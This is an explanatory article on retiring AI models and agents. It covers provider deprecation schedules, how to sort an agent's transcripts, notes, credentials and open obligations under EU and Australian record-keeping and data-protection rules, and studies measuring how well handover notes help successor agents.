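# Handing over an AI system's memory and duties when it is retired

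## What an AI system leaves behind when it is retired

AI companies regularly shut down older models, and organisations regularly replace the software agents they have built on those models. The old system leaves behind records of what it did, unfinished work, promises it made and passwords that still work. Someone has to pass each of these on to a successor, archive it or delete it. A handover is the transfer of records, work and authority from the old system (the predecessor) to the one that takes over its work (the successor). Retirement is the point after which a model or agent no longer serves requests, and deprecation is the notice that comes before it.

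### Model, harness, agent and memory store

A model is the trained network that produces text and actions. By itself it keeps nothing from one request to the next. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) calls it a "stateless inference engine" that turns prompts into responses. The paper describes an agent as a system that runs such a model in a continuing loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, and accumulates state as it goes. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and a place to run. A memory store holds information outside the model until the harness retrieves it.

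When an agent that answers customers' emails receives a message, the harness looks up the customer's earlier messages and any notes about them in the memory store, adds the agent's standing instructions, and sends all of it to the model as one long prompt. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a search of the order database. If it requests a search, the harness runs it, appends the result and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a reply. The harness then saves a record of the exchange. None of this changes the model, so the operator can connect the harness to a different one, and the new model will receive the same instructions and notes in its first prompt.

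An operator can also scrap an agent whose model goes on serving thousands of other customers. The parts often belong to different companies and last for different lengths of time. Since 10 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers have been able to rent a harness that OpenAI runs, with sessions that persist between tasks, and connect their own tools to it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, now requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, according to AI Central's August 2026 newsletter essay *Nothing Lasts Forever*, and few models get that much warning.

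Behaviour learned through fine-tuning is the exception, because it can't be separated from the model. Fine-tuning is further training that stores learned behaviour in the model's weights, so that behaviour is lost with the model.

### Three cases

Often only the model changes and the agent continues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped answering on 30 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* names Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. An operator who follows that advice changes a model name in a configuration file and keeps the harness, the notes and the permissions. The operator will probably still need to make small repairs. For example, Anthropic's newer models reject any non-default value for "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, so a harness that sets one will get an error from the successor.

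In other cases the job stays and a new agent takes it over. OpenAI's Agent Builder, a visual canvas where customers laid out an agent's steps as blocks, closed on the same 30 November. According to OpenAI's *Migrate from Agent Builder*, customers who had exported their agent as code can run that code in their own application or paste it into ChatGPT to have a new "workspace agent" built from it. Customers without an export have to rebuild from whatever requirements, notes and tests they have, writing down what each branch of the old workflow should do, including when a tool fails or a user declines an action. The successor is a different agent and has only the information about the old one that somebody gives it. OpenAI warns that workflows that depend on strict determinism may not carry over faithfully to a workspace agent.

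Which of these two cases applies can depend on the customer. On 17 September 2026 Google replaced the May version of Antigravity, an agent that Google hosts. Customers who read only its final text had to change one name. Customers who ran its tools on their own machines had to handle new names for most of the tools, and file edits that replace a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. For them, an inherited note to "use write_file" is now wrong. They had 18 days to adapt before the May version was due to shut down.

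A service can also close with no successor. Its records can then only be archived or deleted, and a person has to take over any unfinished work. OpenAI ended the app for Sora, its video generator, on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for the programming interface (API) through which other software used it. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* told users to export their content as soon as possible, because OpenAI would then permanently delete the data associated with their use. It said OpenAI might offer a final export window but did not guarantee one. The wind-down of Flowise, a tool for building agents, was faster. According to *AI Agent Builder Sunset*, a blog post by the software vendor StackOne, Flowise's owner Workday published the wind-down notice on 29 July 2026, froze the code at once and set the end of life for 31 August.

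### How often models retire, and with how much notice

Anthropic retired eight Claude models on six dates in the first eleven months of 2026. OpenAI's deprecations page, as of 18 November, lists 34 models and variants due to shut down between 1 December 2026 and 1 April 2027. An organisation that uses several providers has to expect a retirement in most months. Providers' terms differ considerably, and Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives only the earliest date on which a model might be retired.

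| Provider | Minimum notice | What happens to a request afterwards | Dates in November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | It fails with a "not found" error | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30 November) |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | The model does not accept it | Three image model names (1 December); GPT-5, its mini, nano and pro versions, o3 and o3-pro (11 December) |
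| Google, Gemini API | No fixed period on its deprecations page | For several recent models, it goes to a newer model | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash (1 December) |

These minimums have exceptions and limits. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October it gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, although both appear to be generally available models, which should get six under its policy. Anthropic stays close to its minimum, and gave Claude Opus 4.5 exactly 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Its dates also apply only to the platforms it operates. Amazon sets the schedule for customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and Anthropic advises customers of any cloud platform to check the dates themselves and not wait for an email.

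An operator that sees the notice still has to find out which of its systems call the model. Anthropic's console exports a file that breaks usage down by access key and model. TecAdmin (2026), which compiled the three providers' dates on 13 November, recommends searching code and scheduled scripts for the old model names. That search will miss names stored in environment files and secrets managers, which need a separate check.

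### A model that stops and a name that moves

A pinned model name refers to one fixed version. When Anthropic retires that version, requests fail and the agent stops, which is inconvenient but hard to overlook. Google recently handled a retirement differently in its Gemini API. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, then announced on 8 October that it had deprecated the model and was sending requests for the old name to Gemini 3.8 Flash. From then on, an agent pinned to 3.7 Flash ran on a model its operator may never have tried.

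Operators can't always rely on the shutdown date or replacement a provider first announces, as Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. In June, Google gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date and recommended a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the replacement. On 18 September, it said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run until further notice. On 2 November, according to the copy of Google's notes in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and gave 29 days' notice that from 1 December all requests would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at that model's prices. A team that had spent the summer testing the recommended replacement would not have tested the model that its requests were sent to.

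The notice of 2 November lists breaking changes to the way the model calls functions, which is how an agent acts, and removes settings that older code may still send. TecAdmin's claim that code will keep working after the switch, with different answers, speed and cost, therefore seems too optimistic for agents. Retirement can also work differently for the same model on Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, which says that requests to a retired model typically return an error.

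Some model names are meant to move from one model to the next. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whatever model currently serves ChatGPT, and OpenAI changed the model it points to in June, August and October 2026. According to AI Central, a pinned name forces a migration at retirement, while a moving name lets behaviour drift without any event that would prompt a review. For an agent that can spend money, being forced to stop and migrate seems safer, because a moving name passes the agent's authority to a successor without anyone deciding to hand it over.

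### Prompts, builders and tests on the provider's servers

Providers also retire the tools around the models, and these hold state too. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API on 26 August 2026. The service had stored customers' assistants (instructions plus a set of tools) on OpenAI's servers, along with their conversations, which were kept in "threads". According to OpenAI, a thread could store only messages, whereas the "conversations" that replaced threads can also hold tool calls and their results. An archive of old threads alone will therefore show the assistant's messages to people but may omit other actions it took.

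In its *Assistants migration guide*, OpenAI told customers to turn each assistant into a reusable prompt, which was also stored on OpenAI's servers. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI deprecated reusable prompts too and set 30 November as their end date, so customers who had followed the guide had to move a second time. OpenAI now advises them to put their prompt text in their own code.

Agent Builder and Evals, a platform for testing the quality of a model's answers, had the same final date. OpenAI had launched Agent Builder on 6 October 2025, as announced in *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), so it lasted less than fourteen months. The code that customers could export was incomplete. Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) reported that the export left out saved tests and stored prompts, and that customers would have to set up credentials and connections to other services again.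 TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder* adds that customers would also have to redo user permissions by hand. A user in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, warned that exports would work only while the dashboard was up.

Evals ended eleven days before the retirement date for GPT-5 and o3. A team that kept its tests only in Evals lost its description of good behaviour just when it needed one to judge a replacement.

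### The kinds of state, and a worked example

The right-hand column below follows an invented example used throughout. For 14 months, a company's accounts-payable agent has read invoices from suppliers, answered their questions and made payments. The provider will retire the agent's models in 60 days.

| Kind of state | What it is | The invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working history | The step-by-step record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results; research papers call it a trajectory or trace | 9,000 session transcripts |
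| Notes | Short texts the agent saved for its own later use | 1,200 notes |
| Search index | Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, so that a search can find texts of similar meaning | 300,000 chunks of text |
| Fine-tuned weights | Behaviour that further training has stored in a model | One invoice classifier |
| Prompts and permissions | Standing instructions, and the limits on what the agent may do | Its instructions and limits |
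| Open obligations | Things somebody asked the agent to do, or that it promised, and that it has not yet done | 37, five of them promises to suppliers |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys and access grants | Payment and email |
| Habits of people | What staff and outsiders have learned to expect from the system | Staff and suppliers who deal with it |

The upper rows of the table are mostly files, which can be copied, but a copy is not always usable. An index depends on the model that computed its embeddings, and providers retire those models too. Google, for example, shut down text-embedding-004 on 14 January 2026.

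Credentials are different because they usually shouldn't be copied. StackOne, a vendor with an interest in the matter, points out that an agent's workflow and prompts can move to a new platform, but its access grants have to be reissued. The old grants keep working until someone revokes them.

Open obligations are easy to miss because many agents keep no list of them. A promise to a supplier may exist only as a sentence in an email the agent sent. Newer harnesses can record such promises, but in places an operator may overlook. Since 23 October 2026, OpenAI's Agents API has let an agent schedule its own follow-ups. This gives the promise a date and a record, but the record sits in a session on OpenAI's servers, so an operator who exports only the agent's notes would miss it.

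Exports don't include the habits of the people who used the system. In *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user writing on behalf of founders, teams and copywriters who had come to rely on the model asked how to get the same performance from the current ones. Some of that reliance is attachment, as when protests led OpenAI to reverse its first attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In the accounts department, reliance is more likely to be practical. A clerk may have learned which kinds of invoice the agent gets wrong and check only those, but the successor will probably get different kinds wrong.

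Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, which is too short for the company to review everything this agent has stored. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 9,000 transcripts, reading them would take 750 hours, or nearly 19 working weeks, and the company has less than nine. The agent also keeps working during the review, so the count of 37 open obligations will have changed by the time anyone has checked it.

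## Deciding which records to pass on, archive or delete

The company doesn't have time to read all of the invented agent's transcripts, so it has to sort records by store and by kind, and read only samples. It can pass each kind to the successor, put it in an archive that staff can consult but the successor can't search, or delete it. Some records need two destinations. For example, a promise the agent hasn't yet kept goes to the successor, and the email in which the agent made it goes to the archive. The law also limits the choice, because a company must keep certain records for years and delete personal data it no longer needs.

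### Listing the stores and naming their owners

A company that keeps a register of its agents can start there. The register in *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists each agent's identifier, owner, dependencies, capabilities and stage of life. AWS recommends reviewing all agents every quarter and checking which other systems depend on an agent before removing it. It also recommends automating the removal with a script that deletes the agent's resources, revokes its permissions and notifies dependent systems. Automation suits permissions, which people tend to forget, but it is riskier for records because a script that clears an agent's storage may delete the only copy of a promise. The company therefore has to sort the records before it runs the script.

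That register has one entry per agent, but a handover requires one per store. For each store, the company should record who hosts it, what it holds, which dates it covers, whether it includes personal data, how to export it and when the host will delete it. Copies are easy to miss. A supplier's email may be in a transcript, the search index, the mail server and several backups, and deleting one copy leaves the others.

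AWS wants a named expert to answer for each agent, including its retirement. Stores need owners too, and often different ones. The head of accounts payable can judge whether a note about a supplier is still right, but a records manager or a lawyer has to decide how long to keep the transcripts. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that an organisation chart is not enough evidence of human oversight under the EU's AI Act. It looks for evidence such as a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide and a route for escalating problems. A company could apply the same test to the owner of a store.

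Many organisations would struggle to list their AI records. Zinner (2026), in *Owned AI*, a briefing on the website Future Shock, describes how engineers commonly keep prompts in code repositories, lawyers their analysis in private chats and sales staff their AI notes in the customer database. The purchasing department then can't tell what would disappear if a contract ended.

### What a file leaves out

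Zinner argues that an organisation can hold every file its AI systems produced and still be unable to continue the work. In the briefing's invented opening scenario, a vendor's contract ends and two teams keep all their finished documents. The software engineers can still explain each change because their repository holds the tests and the arguments, but the policy team can't explain its documents because its reasoning was in conversations on the vendor's service.

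The accounts-payable agent's notes could fail in the same way. A note that reads "pay this supplier within 45 days" may come from the signed contract or from a remark in an email, and if the two conflict, the successor needs to know which one to follow. Another note, "never combine invoices", may come from a clerk who objected to one combined invoice in March and never meant to make a rule. A third record shows that a manager approved a payment of €18,000, but not whether the approval also covered later payments to the same supplier.

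The company can fix this by attaching this information to each item that the successor will act on: the document it is based on, who made the correction and whether they meant it as a standing rule, and who approved what, within which limits. Zinner would also record what happened afterwards, so that a successor can see whether a decision worked, but doesn't call for logging every interaction. At two minutes each, the 1,200 notes would take 40 hours, which is manageable, and the company can reduce that by starting with notes that affect payments.

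The briefing also draws on Future Shock's exit drills, which included eighty successor runs. The drills are weak evidence because Future Shock ran and published them itself, and eighty runs are few once divided among tasks and conditions. Their value also depends on whether the scorers knew what each successor had received, and whether a successor with no inherited records did the same tasks for comparison.

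A company can learn more from a small test with its own agent. The company gives one copy of the successor only the files, and gives another copy the same files with their sources, corrections and approvals attached. Both copies answer the same twenty questions from real suppliers, and a clerk grades the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

### The order of sorting

1. Stop automatic deletion wherever a lawsuit, an investigation or an audit may need the records. Lawyers call this a litigation hold. Note the date on which each outside host will delete its copy.
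2. Mark the records that a law or contract obliges the company to keep, with the period for each, and assign them to the archive.
3. Choose what the successor needs, including copies of records already bound for the archive. The owner should be able to name a task in which the successor would use the item.
4. Put everything else in the pile for deletion, unless an owner gives a written reason to keep it and an end date.
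5. Export the records to keep and check that people can open them. Then read a random sample of the deletion pile.
6. Delete the pile and its copies, and record what went and when.

The company can check how reliable its sorting rule is by reading a sample of the records marked for deletion. Suppose the rule puts 4,000 transcripts in the deletion pile. Staff read 200 of them at random, which takes about 17 hours at five minutes each. If they find none that should be kept, the company can be about 95% confident that mistakes make up less than 1.5% of the pile, or 60 transcripts. (When a sample of *n* contains no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.) Sixty may still be too many if one of them contains a promise to pay a large sum. Before sampling, the company can search the pile for dates, amounts and phrases such as "we will pay", and move the matches out.

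Exported records also need suitable storage. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* warns government agencies that AI systems generally lack recordkeeping functions. It tells agencies to move the records they must keep into an approved recordkeeping system, with enough metadata to make sense of them. If staff accepted an AI-written record without checking it, the metadata should show that. Without such labels, the agent's unchecked statements would have the same standing in the archive as the accountants' own.

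### Duties to keep

The EU's AI Act sets several record-retention duties for "high-risk" systems. These are systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, or tied to the regulated products in Annex I. An agent that pays invoices probably falls in neither group, but the rules would apply to the company if it used an agent to screen job applicants.

Providers must keep records the longest. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, so a company that builds an agent for its own use can be one. Under the Act's documentation rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, providers must keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by outside assessment bodies for ten years from the day the system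 goes on the market or into service. If a provider puts a system into service in January 2028 and retires it in January 2031, it must keep these documents until January 2038. Each member state decides how the documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must therefore keep the logs from the system's last working day for at least six months after it is retired. A deployer whose logs are on a vendor's servers should settle by contract who will keep them after the shutdown. Article 19 of the EU AI Act also contains a log-retention duty, which Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology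 regulation, lists as applying from 2 December 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 12* defines logs as automatic records of events over the system's lifetime, detailed enough to trace how it functioned. Such a log can be much shorter than a transcript. For a payment, it might include the invoice number, the rule applied, the tool called, the result and the time, but not the supplier's emails.

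These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (Council of the European Union, 2026). The regulation has been in force since 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will apply to a system already in use when the duties start only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the system's model could count as such a change. The relevant paragraph doesn't list which changes qualify, so an operator planning a replacement after the duties start should get legal advice first.

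The same amendment lets the Commission's AI Office order operators under its supervision to retain any data and documents it needs to assess compliance, and fine those that disobey. The Office's power to fine expires five years after an infringement. A deployer that deletes its logs after six months may meet the minimum retention period but have little evidence to defend itself with four years later.

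Sector rules can require more. Banks and other financial institutions, for example, must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Tax and accounting law will probably matter more than the AI Act for the invoice agent, but those rules mainly cover the invoices and payment entries, which the company's accounting system holds separately.

### Duties to delete

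The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016)), allows an organisation to keep data that identify people only for as long as its purposes require. The law makes an exception for archiving in the public interest, but a company's private audit archive is unlikely to qualify. The company must also be able to show that it complies, so it needs a written retention schedule.

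Retiring the system doesn't by itself end the purpose of holding its records, since the company will go on paying suppliers. The company has to ask whether that purpose continues for each kind of record. It does for a current supplier's payment terms, but hardly for a former supplier's explanation that an invoice was late because of illness. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held to meet the obligations imposed*, an organisation must delete data or dispose of them securely once their purpose has ended and it no longer requires them. The GDPR sets no fixed periods for keeping data, so organisations have to take account of retention duties in other laws.

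A company must also take reasonable steps to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay, so passing on a note it knows is wrong about a named person could break the law. People can also request erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR, though the company may keep data that a law requires it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. To answer such a request after the handover, the company must be able to find one person's data in both the successor's memory and the archive.

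The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must delete these data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and may not let other parties access them. If an outside company will run the successor, the provider can't hand these data over with the other records.

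### Government rules for decommissioning

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers an AI system's whole life, including its end. *Statement 40* requires agencies, before shutdown, to define which components they will shut down, disable or reuse, to analyse the effects, and to tell staff, partners and users about the schedule and the alternatives.

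The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 41* requires agencies shutting down an AI system to keep compliance records, including those they create during the retirement. Agencies must also wipe or repurpose servers and storage devices, and make sure that no data remain in terminated cloud services. An agency can meet both requirements only if it moves the compliance records elsewhere before it starts wiping.

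In an addendum for agents, the Digital Transformation Agency adds decommissioning "any agent-specific data or memory" and removing or repurposing each agent's tools and logs. This makes memory a separate item, which ordinary IT checklists may not do. It is unclear whether an agency may give the memory to a successor. The safer reading is that the agency may do so after a recorded decision, and must then clear the predecessor's copy.

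In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and much more general. It calls for an inventory of AI systems and for procedures to phase them out without increasing risk or making the organisation less trustworthy. A company can use the framework to justify having a procedure but will have to write its own retention rules.

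### Keeping transcripts at a lower cost to privacy

Transcripts are the hardest records to sort. If a note is wrong, the transcript is the best source for correcting it, because the note contains only a conclusion. But the transcript also contains everything else people wrote to the agent, such as a sole trader's bank details or a clerk's complaint about a colleague. Keeping all of it for the successor's convenience would be hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement to limit data to what is necessary.

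An encrypted archive with a few named readers keeps the full text available for repairs and disputes. However, the company has to manage the keys, and access is slower because someone must approve each request and the successor can't search the archive. Encrypted personal data remain personal data as long as the company holds the key, so the archive still needs an end date. Encryption makes deletion easier at that point, since Pforzheim University's *GDPR Requirements* treats irreversible destruction of the key as sufficient to make encrypted data non-identifiable. This would also make forgotten backups unreadable. To erase only one supplier's data this way, the company needs a separate key for each supplier and a reliable record of which key opens what.

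Fixed deletion dates are easy to apply because software can enforce them, but if an error is found after the date, the company can no longer check the transcript. The date should therefore depend on how late errors usually appear. If the annual audit is the last time anyone routinely questions a payment, keeping transcripts for 18 months after the system's retirement leaves time for one audit and its follow-up. The company also needs a way to suspend the deletion date for particular records under a litigation hold.

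Redacting records before transfer lets the successor read the history without most of the personal details, but it takes the most work and is easy to do badly. Suppose each transcript contains 20 identifying details and the redaction software misses one in a hundred. Across 9,000 transcripts, 1,800 details would remain, and the company can't have people check every transcript. Redaction can also remove what makes a record useful, such as the name of the person to whom the agent made a promise. Replacing names with consistent codes preserves the connections, but anyone with the list of codes can still identify the people.

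A Danish case shows how partial redaction fails. The taxi company Taxa removed customers' names from its records but kept their phone numbers, arguing that its systems couldn't easily work without them. IAPP reported that the data protection authority rejected this argument and held that the cost of moving to an anonymous structure didn't justify using the numbers beyond the retention period. A company whose old memory store can't delete a specific person's data should expect regulators to reject a similar argument.

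It is probably best to give the invoice agent's successor short extracts, each with the reference number of its transcript, and to keep the original transcripts in an encrypted archive with a deletion date. A clerk who doubts an extract can then check it against the transcript. Redaction is worth the effort only for the few transcripts that the successor has to read at length.

### A successor with wider abilities or another provider

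Under the GDPR, a company may not process personal data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. A more capable successor that pays the same suppliers serves the same purpose, so the change of model alone shouldn't bar the transfer. But if the company also uses the successor to score suppliers' reliability or assess the clerks' work from the old transcripts, that is a new purpose. The company must then either find a separate legal basis or show that the new use is compatible, considering the link between the purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the effects on people and the safeguards.

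An agent with broad abilities can end up using records in these ways without anyone deciding that it should, because it searches any store the harness connects it to. An instruction in the prompt is weak protection against this, so the company would do better to divide the inherited memory by task and give the successor access to supplier records only while it handles invoices.

Moving to another provider adds a recipient of the data. The company needs a data-processing contract with the provider, has to check whether the data will leave the EU and may have to inform the people concerned. The company should also find out how long the provider keeps prompts and whether it trains models on them. Each time the successor retrieves an old email, the harness sends the text to the provider, so a retention promise limited to the memory store would not cover those copies.

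### The accounts-payable agent, store by store

The table assumes that 5,000 of the transcripts contain payment decisions and the other 4,000 contain only answers to routine questions. The National Archives of Australia supports this kind of split. It says organisations should keep more supporting records the more they rely on an AI system's decisions, and that most prompts for low-value work can be deleted.

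| Store | Owner | Pass to the successor | Archive | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 transcripts | Records manager | Extracts on open obligations and disputes | The 5,000 with payment decisions, encrypted, for 18 months | The other 4,000, after the search and sample |
| 1,200 notes | Head of accounts payable | Notes still in use, with source and approver | A dated copy of notes that guided payments | Notes with no current use |
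| Search index | IT manager | Nothing; IT builds a new index from inherited records | Nothing | All 300,000 chunks, once the new index works |
| Invoice classifier | IT manager | The classifier, if it can still run | Its test results and a description of its training data | Spare copies of the training invoices |
| Prompts and permissions | Head of accounts payable | Instructions and limits, after review | A dated copy of both | Working copies |
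| 37 open obligations | Head of accounts payable | All of them | The approved list and the emails behind it | Nothing |
| Credentials | Security manager | Nothing; the successor gets its own | A record of what access the agent had, and until when | All, after revocation |
| Habits of staff | Head of accounts payable | Clerks' written accounts of the errors they check for | Nothing | Nothing |

The company will have to sort the records twice because the agent will keep adding to them until it retires. It has produced about 640 transcripts a month, so it will add nearly 1,300 by then. The first sort, in the opening weeks, can settle the rules and clear the backlog. After the agent's last session, the owners apply the same rules to the records added since the first sort, before anyone runs the script that clears the agent's storage.

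## Writing the handover notes

After the records are sorted, the successor still has to find out where each piece of work stands. Handover notes are a short text it can read for this instead of the working history. They should record what the predecessor tried without success, what it had checked, what it was unsure about and what it planned to do next.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent is retired in the middle of a dispute with a supplier. The accounting system shows an unpaid invoice and a delivery note for a smaller quantity. The successor can't tell from these records whether the agent had already asked the supplier about the difference, or had tried to pay and the bank had refused. It can either guess or spend time searching the mail and asking the clerks.

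### What a successor has to rediscover

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work this rediscovery takes for agents that write software. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that show whether a fix works. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B began each task, and they interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first edit following a failed test. Only 31 tasks reached the third point, so there were 181 interruptions in total.

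At each point, KC and Budathoki froze the code and started several successors from the same frozen copy. Every successor got the original bug report. One got nothing else, and each of the others also got the full log of the predecessor's actions and results, a free-form summary of it, or a note with fixed fields. Three models took the successor's role, for a total of 2,172 runs. The table gives the median number of events per run, where an event is one action by the model or one result from a tool, and the share of runs that ended with the bug fixed.

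| Successor | Code only | Full log | Free summary | Fixed-field note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 175 events, 34.3% solved | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

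Any account of the earlier work reduced the successor's effort, by 20–59% in events and 42–63% in the amount of text it had to process. The smallest reduction, for Gemma with fixed-field notes, is also the least certain. When KC and Budathoki compared matching runs one by one, the 95% interval for that case ran from 1% to 18%. They tried each kind of handover once at each interruption point, but a repeat with three attempts at each of 40 points, using Qwen as the successor, gave similar reductions. The counts leave out the work of writing the notes.

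The gains in tasks solved are less certain. The full log helped all three successors by more than chance would easily explain, but the notes did so only for Devstral. KC and Budathoki also didn't correct for the number of comparisons they made.

Much of Devstral's gain also came from leaving finished work alone. At 61 of the 181 points, the predecessor's code already passed the official tests, although the code didn't show this. With only the code, Devstral kept 77% of these tasks solved and broke the rest. With a free summary, it kept 98%. This difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with summaries. An accounts-payable agent could similarly redo finished work by paying an invoice twice, so the notes should list recently completed work as well as open work.

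At the 110 points where the work was unfinished, successors given only the code solved between 14% and 24% of the tasks. The best kind of handover raised this to between 24% and 28%. Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with none. Notes saved these successors a lot of searching but seldom helped them solve a task they would otherwise have failed.

### Free summaries, fixed fields and full logs

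Software filled in about half of the fixed-field note from the logs. Those fields recorded whether the code had changed, which source files the predecessor had edited, what other files it had left behind, the last test command with its outcome and evidence, and whether the work looked finished. A model then wrote the remaining fields:

- its understanding of the problem
- the work completed
- the evidence it had observed
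- failures and error messages
- what remained uncertain
- what a successor might need to undo
- the recommended next action

The fixed fields made hardly any difference. For each successor, results with the two kinds of note differed by at most six events and about one percentage point. One likely reason is that the free summaries also covered the investigation, edits, tests, uncertainty and next steps.

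Neither note format did better on every task. In one task, only the successor with the fixed-field note succeeded, because the note named the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the predecessor's partial fix. In another, the fixed-field note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor that read it failed, while the one that read the free summary succeeded.

Full logs gave the best results overall, but the median opening prompt was 87,000 characters with a log, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of note. The longest prompt with a log was 471,000 characters. Those logs covered only part of one task, whereas the accounts-payable agent has 9,000 transcripts, too many for a successor to read at the start of every job. A successor can also pick up its predecessor's bad habits from a log.

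Fixed fields are better than a written summary mainly because people can check them more easily. A clerk will notice an empty "last payment attempted" field but probably won't notice a sentence missing from a fluent summary. Fixed fields also let software copy facts such as amounts and dates straight from the logs, so a model can't get them wrong.

KC and Budathoki told every successor to treat the handover as historical evidence and to verify important claims before relying on them. Some successors still trusted a predecessor's mistaken interpretation and based further work on it. An operator should include the same instruction, but successors will still miss some errors.

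### Knowledge that never reaches the notes

A handover note may lack something the successor needs because the writer left it out or because the writer never knew it. In real tasks, it is rarely clear which happened. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) separated the two causes by building 56 small text worlds with hidden rules, so that the correct contents of a note were known before any agent played.

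In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, with no explanation of how they work. Two of the lamps show the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match those settings and the player has made one further move in between. If the player doesn't complete the operation correctly within three moves, everything stops.

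Each attempt at a world is a "life", which scores from 0 to 5 according to how far the player gets. The layout and starting values change between lives but the rules stay the same, so a memorised route is useless to the next player. Each world also has a designer's note that states all the rules in at most 300 characters. Without any note, the weakest of the six models reached the goal in only 0.6% of its lives. Given the designer's note, it succeeded in 95.8%, so 300 characters are enough if the writer knows the rules.

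Liu compared six conditions:

| Condition | What the player of each life receives | What the writer of each note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Relay | A 300-character note from the previous player | The note it inherited and its own life |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note from the previous player | The same, plus the record of every earlier life |
| Record relay | The complete record of all earlier lives | No note |
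| Memory | Everything, because one agent plays all eight lives | No note |
| Oracle | The designer's note | The rules |

In Relay, the ordinary handover, eight agents play one life each and pass on a note. All six models did worse in Relay than in Memory, where the agent has its whole history. The scores below are averages, taken over lives five to eight for Relay and Memory. The last column is the loss (Memory minus Relay) divided by the gain from having the whole history over being uninformed (Memory minus Solo).

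| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds only) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

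For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. For GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek, it did only as well as a single agent after two and a half or three lives. A model that learns more is not always better at passing on what it learned. GPT-5.6 Luna learned more than GPT-6 Luna but lost a larger share of it.

The loss was larger in worlds that took longer to work out. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) in worlds where the single agent first reached the goal within two lives, and about one mark where that agent took more than four lives or never reached it. A player who learns the rule in one life can write it down, but when the rule takes several lives to see, each player has only a fragment of the evidence, doesn't know that it matters and leaves it out.

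The notes fit this explanation. When a rule was correct in one GPT-6.1 Sol note, it was also correct in the next in 89% of cases, but a missing rule was added in the next note in only 14%.

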